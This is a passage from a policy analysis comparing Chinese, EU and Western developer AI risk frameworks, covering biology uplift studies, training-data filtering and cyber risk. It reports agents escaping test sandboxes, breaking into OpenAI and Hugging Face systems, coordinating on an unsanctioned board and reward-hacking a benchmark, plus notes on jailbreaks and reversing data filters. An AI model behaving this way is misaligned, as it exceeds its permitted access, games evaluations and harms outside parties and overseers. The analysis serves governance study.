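Framework 2.0 differs from the other entries in the table. Access to knowledge and uplift often go together, but each can occur without the other. A model that recites a passage from an old textbook gives out weapons knowledge, but it provides no uplift if the reader could have found the book in a library. Another model might contain nothing a censor would mark as sensitive and still be excellent at working out why an experiment failed. The second model could be far more useful to a beginner, because laboratory work depends heavily on skills that people learn by practice and rarely write down.

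However, knowledge is much easier to test for than uplift. A regulator can ask a model a set of questions and mark the answers within an afternoon. Testing for uplift requires comparing what people achieve with and without the model.

Both companies have taken precautions without confirming that a model had reached the relevant threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold then in force, a forerunner of CB-1. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, it reported that the next threshold had also become harder to rule out.

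### Measuring uplift

Researchers have measured help with biology in three main ways, and the effect shrinks as the test gets closer to a real laboratory.

The simplest way to measure a model's knowledge is to give it an exam. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., April 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The model outscored the experts, but the test did not involve anyone trying to use its knowledge.

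A second method is to give people a task on paper or on a computer. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked small groups to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. A larger study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang and colleagues, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results.

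The third method is to test people in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, also published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented a demanding virology procedure. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the trial was investigator-blinded, which makes it harder for hopes or fears about AI to influence the result.

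Only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) completed the core procedure. The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as people without it. The range around this estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get through more of the steps in each task before they failed.

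Only nine of the 153 people finished, so the trial could detect only a very large effect on the final outcome. It therefore doesn't show that AI offers no help. The more reliable finding is that the fourfold advantage on paper did not carry over to the laboratory at anything close to that size.

The trial has other limits. It used models from 2025, which are now more than a year old, and their successors are considerably stronger. The participants were beginners at using AI as well as at biology, and practised users might have got more out of the same models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, so the novices were missing some of the help the models could give.

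The laboratory setting could also lead the trial to overstate or understate what a terrorist group could do. Participants had a working laboratory and legal supplies, which such a group might lack, but the group could have more time, more people and a member with some training. The trial could not cover the whole path to a weapon.

The two companies' caution looks reasonable, even though the trial found only a modest benefit. A company that waited for this kind of proof before adding safeguards would always be acting on evidence about an earlier model. The paper came out about six months after the laboratory work ended, and developers had released newer models by then.

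The studies on paper support the concern of the Chinese clause's drafters that models give ordinary people access to expert knowledge. The results give much less support to the step from acquiring that knowledge to making a weapon. Version 1.0 emphasized the ability that non-experts need, which trials can test.

### Keeping weapons knowledge out of the training data

One countermeasure in version 2.0 is to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. Sheehan and Singer present it together with the new clause, but TC260 had already asked for it in almost the same words in 2024, among the responses to data risks. When the drafters added the warning about retrieval a year later, they kept this measure, which dealt only with knowledge absorbed in training.

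Later research suggests that the remedy works quite well for that purpose. The most thorough test is *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data automatically filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

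The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no visible loss in other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the subject. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models that had learned the material and then received safety training.

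Other experiments also found that filtering pretraining data reduces harmful knowledge, though the size of the effect varies. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that filtering reduced a small model's harmful knowledge by one-third, measured as accuracy above chance. The model's score on multiple-choice questions fell from about 34% to 31%, where guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with.

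In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford studied how model size affects the filtering of training data. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, and used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest, it reduced medical knowledge as much as cutting the computing power used for training by a factor of about 7,000. Their largest models were still small by commercial standards, but the trend is encouraging for filtering the data of much larger ones.

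Much of what a terrorist would want to know about a disease is also what a doctor or vaccine researcher needs, so filtering training data broadly enough to remove the dangerous material can make a model less useful to medicine. TC260's phrase "sensitive data in high-risk fields" does not help a developer decide how much to remove.

Filtering has also proved partly reversible in Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. Black and colleagues later reported that further training on a modest set of such sequences restored part of the missing ability. The results in Deep Ignorance may therefore be too optimistic a guide to biological design tools, where the excluded data are compact and scientists share much of them openly.

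Retrieval is the larger problem. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models relevant documents along with the questions, the models could use the information even though it was not in their training data. Their general knowledge of biology was enough to interpret the text. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it turns to a dangerous subject, helped against this, but not when an attacker combined documents with further training.

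Version 2.0 describes this situation in its mention of retrieval-augmented generation, and excluding training data does not resolve it. Exclusion still has some value, because a model with no background in a subject may fail to identify what to search for or which of two contradictory sources is right, and it is less likely to detect a mistake. How much this slows a determined user is uncertain, because reading a supplied document is easier than finding the right one.

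OpenAI's test of its open-weight model gpt-oss comes closer to realistic conditions. The company had filtered material on CBRN weapons out of the training data. Before release, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and let it browse the web. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level. The team did not compare the model with an unfiltered version, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the filter. A stronger model might also do better with the same web access.

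Whether excluding dangerous data from training is worth the effort therefore depends partly on how a company releases its model. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can also refuse requests, check answers for dangerous content, block particular sources and close accounts, so excluding data adds one more layer of protection. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the refusals and connect a search tool, so excluding data is one of the few safeguards that remain after release. Since many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, TC260's preference for excluding data suits China's industry better than it would suit OpenAI or Anthropic.

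Two further measures from version 1.0 could, in principle, address users who look up dangerous information. In the first, TC260 asked providers to remove features that users might abuse and to limit services according to how customers actually use them. For example, a company that runs a chatbot for schools could restrict its searches to approved sources. The second measure is tracing end use. Both require a provider who can see what customers are doing, and neither helps once someone has downloaded the model and runs it on a private computer.

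## Cyber risk and attacks that agents start themselves

Framework 1.0 put cyber weapons in the same entry as nuclear, biological and chemical ones. Cyber risk differs from those dangers because AI can be the target of an attack as well as a tool for one. For example, an attacker might copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or get a model to write code for breaking into a bank. TC260 lists both kinds of attack as risks. The EU's Code of Practice and the Western developers use their cyber categories mainly for attacks made with AI, and treat protecting a developer's own models as a security duty.

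In 2026 regulators and developers also had to classify attacks that an agent starts, without being asked, while working on an assigned task. Framework 3.0 has an entry for these attacks, but the Western texts cover them only through a combination of two categories.

### Attacks on AI systems

In version 1.0, TC260 spread attacks on AI, such as parameter theft and data poisoning, across the branch for inherent risks. It linked theft and tampering mainly to commercial and operational harms: infringed intellectual property, leaked business secrets, wrong decisions and breakdowns. Version 3.0 explicitly lists theft of weights, but neither version's entry on theft covers what a thief might do with a dangerous model.

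The EU and the Western developers worry about model theft mainly because a thief can remove the model's refusals as easily as someone who downloads an open-weight model can.

The Code of Practice covers theft in a separate commitment from the four named risks. The text hosted by the Future of Life Institute requires providers to protect their models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The threats include insiders and models that copy out their own weights. A provider is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, since stealing it would add little risk.

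OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie stronger weight protection to their capability thresholds. DeepMind's security measures apply across its risk domains, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to other kinds of attack on AI, such as poisoned data and crafted inputs. The European headings leave out half of the Chinese list, but most of the missing items appear in European rules as requirements for providers.

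The European arrangement has the advantage of stating why theft matters, but the Chinese one applies to systems of any size. TC260's framework treats the poisoning of a small company's customer service model as a security problem, even though the model is far less capable than frontier models.

### How the Chinese clauses on misuse developed

The first version of the framework described attacks made with AI in two entries. The one on cyberspace listed ways AI can automate attacks or make them more efficient, including finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails. TC260 concluded that these uses make attacks easier to launch and harder to defend against. The entry on dual-use technology covered the larger danger of cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of targets.

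In both entries, a person intends the attack. TC260's countermeasures hardly addressed this danger. Under cyberspace risks, it proposed one measure to stop people from tampering with a model and another to protect sensitive data in the model's output, but neither would stop a criminal from using an intact model to write a phishing email. The closest countermeasure was under real-world risks, where TC260 told providers to remove features that people might abuse.

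Framework 2.0 leaves cyber weapons out of its clause on weapons of mass destruction. The new concern that year was access to models. Sheehan and Singer identified the abuse of open-source models as one of two growing worries in the document. Their example of criminals who train "malicious models" also applies to hacking, since a criminal could retrain an open-source model on attack code.

TC260 also treated cyber misuse as a matter of forbidden information in its guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, published in 2025, a week after version 2.0. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines list AI that shares techniques for hacking or data theft as an example of a "content security" incident, the same class as other harmful and illegal information. The weapons clause from the same month similarly treats the danger as a model passing on knowledge. This approach does not fit an agent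 that carries out a cyberattack itself.

By 2026 the framework's focus had shifted from what a model tells people to what it does. The cybersecurity group in TC260's third version has three entries.

The entry on the spread of attack capability extends the earlier idea that AI lowers the threshold for attacks. Attackers can now give orders in ordinary language and have AI carry out complex attacks. They may even build and pass on autonomous cyber weapons, which would make attacks larger, more persistent and harder to detect. An espionage campaign from September 2025 comes close to this description. Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* quotes Anthropic's account of the campaign, which the company attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state group. The group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into attempting to enter about thirty organisations, and a small number of the attempts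 succeeded. The AI did much of the work, but people had chosen the targets and wanted the result.

In the entry on defence, TC260 warns that traditional protection could suffer "structural" failure if AI can keep changing its methods of attack. Such protection relies on fixed rules and samples of past attacks, as when antivirus software compares a file with a list of known malware. A list of old attacks is of little use against an attack that differs each time. TC260 adds that AI is developing unevenly, which upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace, but does not specify whose capabilities it means. The most natural reading is those of countries, since TC260 complains in an entry in the inherent branch about foreign states that hold back technology, but the point would also apply to a hospital facing a well-funded criminal group.

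The third entry covers autonomous attacks, in which an agent pursuing a legitimate task oversteps the rules, forms the intention to attack by itself, and carries out the attack on its own. In a serious case, this might cause a widespread incident without warning. According to a boxed note, developers give agents access to networks, programs and files, and a mistake in the model's reasoning can lead directly to a real action if the limits on its behaviour, the isolation of its test environment and the monitoring are all too weak.

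Chinese researchers had expected part of this. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks* (Fang, Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) named three likely future trends: attacks that adapt to their surroundings, attacks by machines that cooperate without central control, and attacks that evolve. The paper is about how AI would help attackers, and recommends that China build matching capabilities as well as defences. Later work added the risk of an agent attacking as a side effect of an ordinary assignment.

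The new entry matters because the usual safeguards against misuse target bad requests or bad users. When an agent starts an attack while carrying out a legitimate request, a filter that blocks requests for malware won't stop it, and closing the account would punish a user who did nothing wrong. The remaining defences are limits on what the agent can access and monitoring of its actions by people or software.

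### Western definitions and levels

The Code defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems such as infrastructure. As with CBRN weapons, the risk includes significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing their potential impact. The Code's examples are automated vulnerability discovery, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), use in live operations and attacks at greater scale.

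This is close to TC260's entry on the spread of attack capability, and both mention lower barriers, but the European definition sets a minimum scale. A model that helps a teenager break into a neighbour's email would count as misuse under every version of the Chinese framework, but not as systemic risk under the Code. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report by an industry body of frontier developers, also emphasizes lower barriers. It stresses that the same abilities help defenders find and repair weaknesses, which makes this category harder to police than biological weapons.

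OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model with tools reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown vulnerabilities of every severity, and write working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

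In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The rating means OpenAI judged the model able to cause such harm, not that anyone had used it to do so.

Google DeepMind assesses cyber risk by looking for the stages of an attack where AI could save the most time or money. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to identify these stages. They then built 50 test problems that cover an attack from early reconnaissance to its final effects. They reason that AI helps attackers most with steps that take a lot of time or money, where it might reduce weeks of work to an afternoon. They concluded that models on their own were unlikely to give attackers a breakthrough, but results from 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

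The third version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The first version, from 2024, also had a level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations. The current version puts more weight on the added harm and less on how much of an attack the model automates.

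Anthropic's previous policy named cyber operations as a capability it would investigate, but its current list has no general threshold for them. The company watches for hacking by its customers and publishes what it finds. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic found that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude for what it called an "autonomous vulnerability research program". The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and Anthropic said two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If Anthropic is right about who they were, the case is an example of the lower barrier to cyberattacks that TC260 had been describing since 2024.

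| Text | Who begins the attack | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | A person | AI automates attacks or makes them more efficient |
| Framework 3.0, spread of capability | A person giving orders in ordinary language | AI greatly lowers the technical threshold |
| Framework 3.0, autonomous attacks | The agent | It oversteps the rules during a legitimate task and attacks |
| EU Code | Mainly malicious actors | The model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
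| OpenAI, High | Not specified | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified, though someone may supply a general goal | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems, or runs a new kind of attack alone |
| Google DeepMind, third version | Mainly a malicious actor | The model adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, version 3 | No general cyber threshold | Sabotage by a model may qualify under another heading |

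The Western levels specify more precisely than anything in the Chinese group how capable a model must be, but TC260 is more precise about who starts the attack, which the developers' levels mostly do not specify.

### What a cyber test measures

Developers and governments measure these abilities mainly with mock attacks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find hidden text by exploiting a flaw in a practice system. Simulations of a whole attack are harder because the model must work through a network, using what it learned at each step in the next.

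Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models the UK's AI Security Institute had tested, and the second to complete one of its multi-step cyber simulations from beginning to end. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier shown what the institute called "significant improvement" on such simulations. In the institute's view, the two results together suggest that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models.

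A completed simulation is good evidence that a model can connect the stages of an attack, but weaker evidence that it could do so at a real company, where staff may notice something odd and disconnect a machine halfway through. To decide whether the result amounts to High or Critical, OpenAI would also have to judge how well protected the simulated network was.

The test can't show whether a model would attack without being told to, because the testers tell it to. They often reduce the model's safeguards to measure its full capability, which leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection. Several agents have got past that isolation. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the same institute found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a cyber evaluation. Some of the models' attacks,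 which nobody had requested, reached real people and organisations, although the institute knew of no real-world harm.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model that was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and was running with reduced safeguards.

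METR found that about 1,200 of the agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Five years earlier, Fang and colleagues had predicted cooperation without central control, but among machines that an attacker had deployed.

OpenAI said the models were trying to solve the evaluation problem and had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the ExploitGym benchmark. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously as it worked out what it could do. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal an answer key, but on either account they broke into another company's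 systems to do better in a test.

Specialists call this reward hacking, which means that an agent raises its score without doing the task as its designers meant. The best-known example, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, is a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which an agent playing a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling the same three targets and never finishing the race. A team at Alibaba argued in June 2026 that long optimisation towards an imperfect goal makes such behaviour unavoidable. If so, better instructions will not remove the risk in TC260's third entry, because a legitimate task is enough to trigger it.

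Outside researchers have checked OpenAI's account of the attack, but not its account of how the behaviour behind it began. OpenAI (2026) brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and inform its own technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis runs to 91 pages but covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked them to examine. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that, according to the company, the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier.

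Chinese state media covered the case before Framework 3.0 appeared. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), an article from the magazine Beijing Review, described it as the first time an autonomous agent had carried out a real cyberattack "with no human direction". The agents did decide to attack Hugging Face without human direction, but people had directed much of what came before, since OpenAI's staff had set the agents a hacking test and lowered their safeguards.

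### Where each scheme would put it

A reader would need two entries in Framework 1.0 to classify what the agents did, and neither would fit well. The entry on AI used for cyberattacks fits the intrusion but assumes that someone misused the system. The entry on uncontrollable AI fits the way the agents acquired outside resources on their own, but it is about the future and also mentions self-awareness and an attempt to seize control from humans, neither of which appears in the reports.

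One of the first version's countermeasures fits this risk better than its risk categories do. TC260 asked for better detection of attacks on platforms where many AI models or systems come together, so that an attack on the platform would not spread to the models. Hugging Face is such a platform. TC260 presumably had human intruders in mind, but the advice is just as useful against an agent.

Under Framework 2.0, the July incident similarly falls partly under misuse and partly under escape from human control. That version describes escape as starting with a sudden leap in machine intelligence, but capable models, a score for them to improve and weak isolation were enough to cause the July incident.

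One entry in Framework 3.0 fits this case, though imperfectly. In it, TC260 refers to an agent that forms the intention to attack by itself. These agents had a legitimate task, overstepped its rules, decided to attack an outside company and did so. However, they were already taking part in a hacking test, so only the choice of target was their own. An accounting agent that broke into a bank to finish a report on time would fit better.

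TC260's boxed note on model behaviour also mentions, without naming a company, models that broke into real systems to improve a test score. The note may refer to the July break-in, since the timing and motive fit, but other cases were public by then. Wang Lihong's warning earlier that month also covered attacks on real production systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

Under the EU Code, the incident needs two categories. Cyber offence covers the type of harm, but its definition concerns models that enable attacks, mainly by malicious actors, and nobody wanted this attack. Loss of control covers how the agents evaded their limits, but it doesn't distinguish a cyberattack from, for example, breaking out to mine cryptocurrency. A provider would have to examine both risks and connect them in its scenarios. The Code allows this, and a careful provider would probably do it after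 July 2026. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) presents autonomous cyber operations as a governance gap for Europe.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also separates the ability to break into a real company, which it puts under the tracked category of cybersecurity, from the tendency to do so without permission, which it puts under the research categories of long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. These research categories have no levels. OpenAI made the same distinction when it concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

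| Scheme | Nearest entries | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | Abuse for cyberattacks; AI becoming uncontrollable | Two needed, both poor |
| Framework 2.0 | Misuse in the application branch; escape from control in the secondary branch | Two needed, both poor |
| Framework 3.0 | Autonomous cyberattacks | One fits well |
| EU Code | Cyber offence; loss of control | Two needed, good together |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cybersecurity; research categories on autonomy and undermining safeguards | Needs both groups, and only cybersecurity has levels |

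A single category makes incidents easier to report and count, and it makes the problem hard to overlook. It is less clear that a single category is better for preventing incidents. Engineers trying to prevent break-ins have to deal separately with what the model can do, what it tends to do and what it can access, and the European and American schemes already separate the first two. Some of the difference is due to timing, because TC260 wrote its entry in the year the problem became public, while the Code and the Preparedness Framework both date from 2025.

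### Kimi K3 and the test sandbox

Chinese models have also escaped test environments. In August 2026 Kimi K3, the leading model of the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. The UK's AI Security Institute had developed the sandbox, but an American company, Frontier Security, reported the escape, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. Several reports call it the institute's sandbox, which can give the impression that the British government ran the test.

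The company was testing the model's defensive skills at the time. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* explains that Kimi K3 reached information outside the test through a misconfigured sandbox, without needing an unknown vulnerability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reported similar errors in environments set up by an evaluation partner, Irregular.

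This was a smaller event than the one in July. In the earlier American cases, the models had also hacked outside institutions (Insurance Journal, 2026). Kimi K3's escape would fit Framework 3.0's entry on model behaviour that departs from expectations better than its entry on autonomous attacks, because the model crossed a boundary but is not known to have attacked anyone's systems beyond it. Both entries would apply if it had.

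The British institute did examine a separate question, how skilled Kimi K3 is at attacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint evaluation with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, around the time of the model's release. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and did better than any earlier open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

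A model can therefore escape a badly built sandbox even if it is not among the best at hacking. The lack of refusals is arguably the more lasting problem, because Moonshot cannot add them to copies people have already downloaded.

Refusals also hinder defenders, however. According to The Standard, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. Investigators have to handle malicious code, so a model that refuses everything suspicious will refuse their requests too. TC260 describes the same difficulty in 3.0 when it complains that closed models are poor at telling situations apart.

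It is harder to establish how other Chinese models have behaved in testing. Colville found that Chinese laboratories' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed, and sometimes crashed internal infrastructure. None of the papers describes an agent that broke through a properly secured sandbox or attacked an outside party. Since 2025, China has required companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so the absence of a known Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face case is weak evidence that none has happened. The lack of a public reporting requirement may also explain why TC260 drew on "industry reports" of such behaviour without citing a Chinese company, since American companies had published theirs.

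### The state security minister's claim

The day before Framework 3.0 came out, the Cyberspace Administration's journal published a warning by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, about American models. Martin reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capability. He argued that some countries and organisations can now find many vulnerabilities, link them into an attack path and complete complex hacking tasks, and that this poses serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

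Chen's claim is about what the models can do, and he did not allege that anyone had used either of them against China. The British evaluations support his general point that the underlying model families had become much better at multi-step attacks. They are not evidence about American intentions, and Chen offered none.

Much of Chen's argument matches the new group of cybersecurity risks. He said AI drastically lowers the technical barriers and cost of attacks, as TC260 does in its entry on the spread of attack capability. He also described a fully automated contest of "AI versus AI", which follows the same logic as the warning that static defences will fail. But Chen named two American products, while TC260 wrote only of uneven development. He also discussed only attacks by people and states, leaving out the danger that an agent could start an attack by itself while doing a legitimate task.

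Cyberattacks were one of six risks in the article. The others, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, were threats to political security, leaks of secrets, monopolies that worsen unequal technological development, effects on social governance and changes in warfare. The minister put political security first and said that hostile forces use cheap AI-generated material to spread rumours. On leaks, he complained that some Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products.

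Chen did not mention China's own offensive cyber operations, which Western researchers routinely report despite Beijing's denials. That omission makes the article a poor guide to the overall balance of threats, but it does not make the warning about capabilities wrong. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a similar warning that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin notes that reports of vulnerabilities have reached record levels since then, but nobody has yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks.

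## Risks that only one side lists

In his article, Chen Yixin put threats to political security first and also complained of technological monopolies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test for neither under their safety policies. TC260 lists several risks of this kind, including illegal content and foreign export controls. Most of them have a counterpart in Western law or guidance, often in a text not about advanced AI. A risk missing from a developer's policy may therefore still be regulated.

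### Illegal content and ideological security

The reference to ideological security dates from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). In version 3.0, TC260 twice mentions "illegal information" among the inherent risks and names injection attacks and false or biased training data as possible causes.

Western developers also defend against injections that get past a model's guardrails, which they call jailbreaks. The technique is the same everywhere, but which outputs count as failures depends on local law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. If a user tricked a chatbot into giving an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, a Chinese tester would probably record a successful attack, while a European tester would see an ordinary answer.

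TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services list 31 risks in five groups, the first of which is content that violates core socialist values. Sheehan and Singer see a similar order of importance in China's binding AI rules, where privacy, discrimination and effects on labour have been supplementary concerns.

European law deals with illegal content mainly through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risk that their services spread it. EU and national laws define what is illegal, which in Germany includes Holocaust denial. NIST's profile for generative AI lists dangerous, violent or hateful content as a risk, and AI companies ban much of the same material in their terms of use.

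Ideological security is harder to match. The nearest American text is a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order covers only federal purchases, so companies may still sell the public models with any political slant. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Both governments treat the political output of a rival's models as a security matter, but only China requires public chatbots to follow an official ideology.

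China's Ministry of State Security treats even deceptive advertising as a political security risk. In a notice carried by the news site Huanqiu, it describes sellers who flood the web with invented product descriptions and fake reviews. Chatbots pick these up during training or when they search, and a small amount of false material can become the "standard answer". The ministry argues that foreign forces could easily exploit this trade, which partly crosses borders, and lists harm to political security among the risks. Western security engineers would recognise the method as data poisoning but would probably classify fake reviews as fraud. The ministry is right that the same method could also spread propaganda.

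### Cognitive warfare and information cocoons

Cognitive warfare is an attempt to weaken or influence a country by changing how its population thinks. In 2024, TC260 described it as the use of AI to spread fake news, images and videos, promote terrorism and extremism, interfere in other countries' internal affairs and endanger their sovereignty. It added that automated social media accounts can gain the power to set the public agenda.

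Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two scholars of international relations in Beijing, explain the mechanism in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (The Impact of Generative AI on International Security, 2025). Generative AI produces large amounts of material quickly and cheaply, which helps every kind of international actor that wages such campaigns. It also lets them change their messages faster than human writers could, and keeps false information circulating for a long time. Jia and Wang conclude that the technology will inevitably deepen divisions between states and raise the risk of conflict. "Inevitably" is too strong, because people may not read the extra material or be persuaded by it. The paper makes a stronger case that generative AI lowers the cost of a campaign than that it helps the campaign succeed.

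NIST's profile covers many of the same risks under "information integrity", which includes large-scale disinformation. But the subject is also politically contested in the United States. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its main AI risk framework, so a new government that disagrees with a risk category can have it removed from an American list.

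Information cocoons are a milder problem. TC260 warns that AI services collect data on people's wants, preferences and habits, then offer them more of the same. OhmyNews explains the metaphor by saying that people spin the thread around themselves with the algorithm's help. The term originated in the United States, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it in his 2006 book *Infotopia*.

EU and Chinese law are similar on this point. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on a profile of the user, and China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let users turn personalisation off. TC260's countermeasure is to set strict limits on systems that use people's questions to profile their identity, preferences and thinking, which resembles European data protection rules.

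How much harm cocoons do is less certain. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) describes an experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,000 American users around the 2020 election. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment covered three months of a news feed, so it does not show what happens when someone talks to an agreeable chatbot every day for years.

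### Harmful manipulation: who is protected, and from whom?

The European category closest to the Chinese cognitive risks is harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must examine. The Code defines it as enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Code emphasises long conversations in which people do not notice the influence. The relevant harm is to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

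The AI Act separately bans systems that use hidden, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Harm to one person is enough, so a shopping assistant that exploited a gambler's distress to sell him a ruinous loan could break the ban without affecting any election.

| Text | What it protects | Who might manipulate | Can a state be the manipulator? |
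|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, cognitive warfare | Sovereignty, social order, public values | Anyone who uses AI for this purpose | Yes, against other countries |
| Framework 1.0, information cocoons | Users' access to varied information | Services that personalise content | Not addressed |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | A person's informed choice | Any provider or user of the system | Yes, except for military and national security purposes |
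| EU Code | Large populations, decision-makers, democratic processes | Anyone the model enables | Yes, though the Code does not single states out |
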